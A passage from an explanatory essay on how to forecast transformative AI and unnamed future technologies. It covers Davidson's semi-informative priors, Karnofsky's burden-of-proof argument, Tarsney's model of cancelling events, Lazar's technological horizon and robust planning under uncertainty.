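chance of success in the next m trials = m / (N + n + m − 1)

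Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2. Davidson chose N by looking at comparable efforts. He listed 11 successes in ambitious fields of science and technology, which took a median of 75 years, and noted that mathematicians solve about 1 in 170 of their notable open conjectures each year. He settled on a range of 100 to 1,000 for N, with 300 as his best guess. An N of 300 puts the chance of AGI by 2036 at 16/379, or 4.2%.

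The answer also depends on when the trials began. These are his results for AGI by 2036:

| First-trial probability | Start in 2000 | 1956 | 1650 | 5000 BC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 12% | 8.9% | 3.3% | 0.22% |
| 1/300 | 4.8% | 4.2% | 2.3% | 0.22% |
| 1/1000 | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.2% | 0.20% |

Each date has some justification. Computing power comparable to the brain's had become affordable by about 2000. Philosophers began trying to represent reasoning with symbols in about 1650. People have arguably been trying to automate their work since civilisation began, but a year in ancient Egypt should not count as much as a year today. When Davidson weighted each year by the pace of technological progress, the period from 5000 BC to 1956 counted as 139 trials, and the result for a first-trial probability of 1/300 rose from 0.22% to 3.1%.

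Changing what counts as a trial made a larger difference. When he counted every 1% increase in all the AI research ever done as a trial, his central estimate doubled to 8%. When he based trials on the computing power behind the largest AI systems, it rose to 15%, partly because he gave half the weight to a later starting date. Research and computing power were both growing quickly, so the years to 2036 would contain many more trials. He combined the three versions, allowed a 10% initial chance that AGI is impossible, and arrived at 8% by 2036, with a range of 1% to 18%. For 2100 he got 20%, with a range of 5% to 35%.

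The method deliberately ignores how close researchers are to succeeding. If AGI has not arrived by the end of 2026, the calendar version with a first-trial probability of 1/300 puts its chance by 2036 at 10/379, or 2.6%. The estimate has fallen from 4.2% over six years in which AI went from GPT-3, a language model that often failed at simple arithmetic, to solving research-level mathematics problems. Davidson lists the method's failure to account for such progress as a weakness. A commenter on *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a guide to the method, made the harsher objection that AI research had no clear "first trial", so it makes no sense to give one a probability.

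The method also can't cover a residual category of unnamed technologies. Nobody has started trying to build something that nobody has thought of, so there is no starting date and no failures to count.

### The burden of proof

Karnofsky uses these priors to answer people who find his forecasts too wild to accept without extraordinary evidence. He considers this a reasonable first reaction, and thinks such people usually have in mind a simple view that makes the claim seem very unlikely. For example, a founder may have good arguments that her start-up will be the next Google, but almost no start-ups become the next Google. The burden of proof then depends on which simple view someone starts from.

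Under Bayes' rule, the odds after seeing evidence are the odds beforehand multiplied by how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Davidson's 20% probability by 2100 is odds of 1 to 4, and Karnofsky's two thirds is odds of 2 to 1. To get from Davidson's figure to his own, Karnofsky needs evidence that is eight times as likely if transformative AI is coming this century as if it isn't. That is a demanding requirement, but detailed evidence about AI could plausibly meet it. Someone who starts from 20% and ends at 5% also needs evidence, which must be nearly five times as likely if transformative AI isn't coming this century as if it is.

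Karnofsky gives a 15% to 30% chance that this is the most important century in history, a claim that needs much stronger evidence. If humanity lasts for billions of years, an average century has less than a 1 in 10 million chance of being the most important. He argues that this century is unusual because it comes so early and because technology is changing so fast, which raises the starting figure to about 1 in 1,000. Raising that to between 15% and 30% still requires evidence that is about 180 to 430 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false.

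Karnofsky cites a review that found only one period of excessive optimism about thinking machines, from 1956 to about 1973, although people often start from the assumption that enthusiasts have always expected them soon. After that period, few experts seem to have expected human-level AI in the medium term, and the excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about programs that did narrow commercial tasks. One such period is a reason for some caution about later forecasts, but hardly a reason to dismiss them.

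Before considering the details of AI, Karnofsky claims only that transformative AI "or something equally momentous" is somewhat likely this century. This is close to a forecast that leaves the technology unspecified, and the general history he relies on supports it better than it would support a forecast about AI in particular.

### Efforts that later events cancel

Unforeseen events can also undo what people do about a forecast. Christian Tarsney, a philosopher, asks in *The epistemic challenge to longtermism* (2023) whether this makes it pointless to try to improve the far future. He assumes that events capable of cancelling the effect of present efforts occur at a constant rate, r. The chance that the effect still exists after t years is

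e^(−rt)

Suppose a government passes a law in 2026 to keep AI under human control, and there is roughly a 1% chance each year that some unforeseen event will make the law irrelevant. The law then has an 87% chance of still mattering in 2040 and a 48% chance in 2100.

Tarsney compares two ways of spending $1 million. Vitamin A supplements would save about 333 lives. Work to prevent human extinction would, on his cautious assumptions, raise humanity's chance of surviving the next thousand years by about two in a hundred trillion. In the version of his model where people eventually settle other star systems, so many lives are at stake that the extinction work has the higher expected value if r, the rate of cancelling events, is below about 0.000135 a year, or one every 7,400 years on average. The astronomer Martin Rees gave humanity a 50% chance of not surviving the century, which implies a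 rate about 50 times that threshold.

The constant rate is the model's weakest assumption, since nobody has a record of such events from which to estimate it. Uncertainty about the rate also changes the result. If r is equally likely to be 1% or 0.01%, the chance that an effect lasts a thousand years is about 45%, whereas using the average of the two rates would give only 0.6%. Almost all of the 45% comes from the lower rate, under which the future is much more stable than people fear. Tarsney concludes that long-term efforts do well in his models if people maximise expected value, but that on some plausible views this result depends on tiny probabilities of enormous benefits.

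### Looking less far ahead

A forecaster can also choose a shorter period, which leaves less time for unknown advances. Daron Acemoglu limited his 2024 estimate of AI's economic effects to the next ten years. If unnamed technologies have a 15% chance of transforming society over the 74 years to 2100, and that chance is spread evenly, they have about a 2% chance of doing so in the next ten years.

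Limiting forecasts to ten years doesn't help people whose decisions have longer effects. A power station that a company starts building in 2026 may still be running in 2070, so the company needs some view of demand after 2036. Readers can also easily mistake a forecast that stops after ten years for a prediction that little will happen afterwards.

In *Anticipatory AI Ethics*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2025) limits how far ahead to look by what people can understand instead of by a number of years. His "technological horizon" contains the futures that people can understand reasonably well from present AI and present institutions. Within it, he advises asking what a particular ability would make more or less likely instead of predicting how everything will turn out. For example, AI agents that carry out long tasks by themselves might stall,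 match a competent computer user or far surpass one, and Lazar examines the consequences of each case without having to decide which will happen. He expects capable agents to concentrate power if the companies that already dominate online platforms control them.

He believes such work has succeeded before. Researchers warned early that decision-making software could discriminate against minorities, and he credits them with keeping the harm smaller than their readers might have feared. This is plausible but hard to prove, because the harm would also have been smaller than expected if the warnings had been exaggerated.

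Lazar thinks transformative AI probably lies within the horizon. He sees a real chance that today's leading AI companies will build it within a decade, with a design similar to present systems. But many of the AI's inventions may lie beyond the horizon. He compares predicting the results of unlimited scientific progress to predicting what someone would do with infinite wishes from a genie. His method also holds society roughly fixed, which he admits is hard to do for a technology that would affect every part of it.

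### Plans that survive a wrong forecast

Planners sometimes look for a plan that does fairly well in many futures, so that they don't have to rely on a single forecast. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed a method for this in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). They used computers to test policies against many scenarios, find the conditions under which each policy failed, and improve it.

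A small made-up example shows the reasoning. A government can afford one of three plans, and its advisers estimate what percentage of the damage each would prevent:

| Plan | Danger from AI | Danger from biotechnology | Unforeseen danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect AI laboratories | 80 | 10 | 10 |
| Monitor for new viruses | 10 | 80 | 10 |
| Build general emergency services | 50 | 50 | 40 |

One common rule is to choose the plan whose largest possible regret is smallest. Regret is the gap between a plan's result and the best available result in the same future. Inspecting AI laboratories could fall short by 70 points if the danger came from biotechnology, and so could monitoring viruses if the danger came from AI. General emergency services never fall short by more than 30 points, so they are the robust choice.

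Emergency services are the more robust choice, but they can prevent less damage on average. If the danger has a 70% chance of coming from AI, 10% from biotechnology and 20% from something unforeseen, inspections would prevent 59% of the damage on average and emergency services only 48%. If the other two dangers stay in the same proportion to each other, inspections do better whenever AI's share is above about 53%. The government therefore only needs to judge whether AI's share is above or below that figure, not forecast it exactly. The last column is the weakest part of the comparison, because nobody can really test a plan against a danger that nobody has described.

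Researchers can prepare for an unknown virus from a known family, as the development of a Covid-19 vaccine showed. Researchers at the American company Moderna and the National Institutes of Health settled on the vaccine's design on 13 January 2020, two days after Chinese scientists had published the virus's genetic sequence, and the first volunteer received it on 16 March. Nobody had named this virus in advance, but the researchers had spent years developing messenger RNA technology and had studied a related coronavirus.

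Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, more directly challenges the habit of predicting in her book *Prophecy* (2026). According to the Institute for Ethics in AI's *New book by Dr Carissa Véliz explores the power of prediction*, she argues that forecasts are seldom neutral and often shape the future they describe. She calls them "power moves disguised as quests for knowledge" and holds that predictions about people are guesses, never facts. Anyone who accepts this has a reason to put preparation ahead of prediction, since preparations such as spare hospital beds are useful whichever forecast turns out to be right.

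Forecasts of AI give her argument some support. Fisher and Severini note that the belief that AI will transform society pressures companies and governments to develop it first. A company that calls superintelligence inevitable may also be raising money to build it. But a forecast can serve someone's interests and still be accurate, so readers need to check its record as well as its author's motives. People can also make useful predictions about human affairs, as Metaculus's users have done over horizons of months to a few years.

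In *Prediction, Power, and the Fight for the Future* (2026), a review of the book in The Philosopher, Martin Cohen objects that Véliz ends by recommending withdrawal, advising readers to live in the present and enjoy missing out on what the prophets offer. He asks whether conservationists and people trying to stop the bombing of civilians are wrong to care about possible futures. His objection also applies to preparation, because nobody can prepare for everything. A hospital manager who adds beds instead of backup generators is predicting that the hospital will run short of beds before it runs short of power.

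### Plans that need a name

Someone who expects an upheaval but has no idea what will cause it can still support plans that work whatever the cause. Unemployment insurance pays a translator who loses her job to AI just as it pays a miner who loses his to cheap solar power. Food reserves, spare hospital beds and a government that can pass emergency laws quickly would also help in many kinds of upheaval.

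Other plans require people to know how a particular technology works. An inspector checking whether an AI model can break into computer networks needs access to the model, a suitable test and staff who understand the results. A company that sells made-to-order DNA can screen its orders for dangerous viruses, but this would not stop an AI system from hacking. Governments can control exports of advanced chips only because they know that AI developers need them.

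Whether a forecast needs to name a technology often depends on how long it would take to make that technology safe. If engineers could do so within a few months of its arrival, governments could wait to see which technology arrived. But researchers have worked for more than a decade on making advanced AI reliably follow its users' intentions, and they have not solved the problem. Anyone who thinks this work might take another ten years, and that transformative AI might arrive within ten, has to name AI now, even if they expect something else to matter more by 2100.
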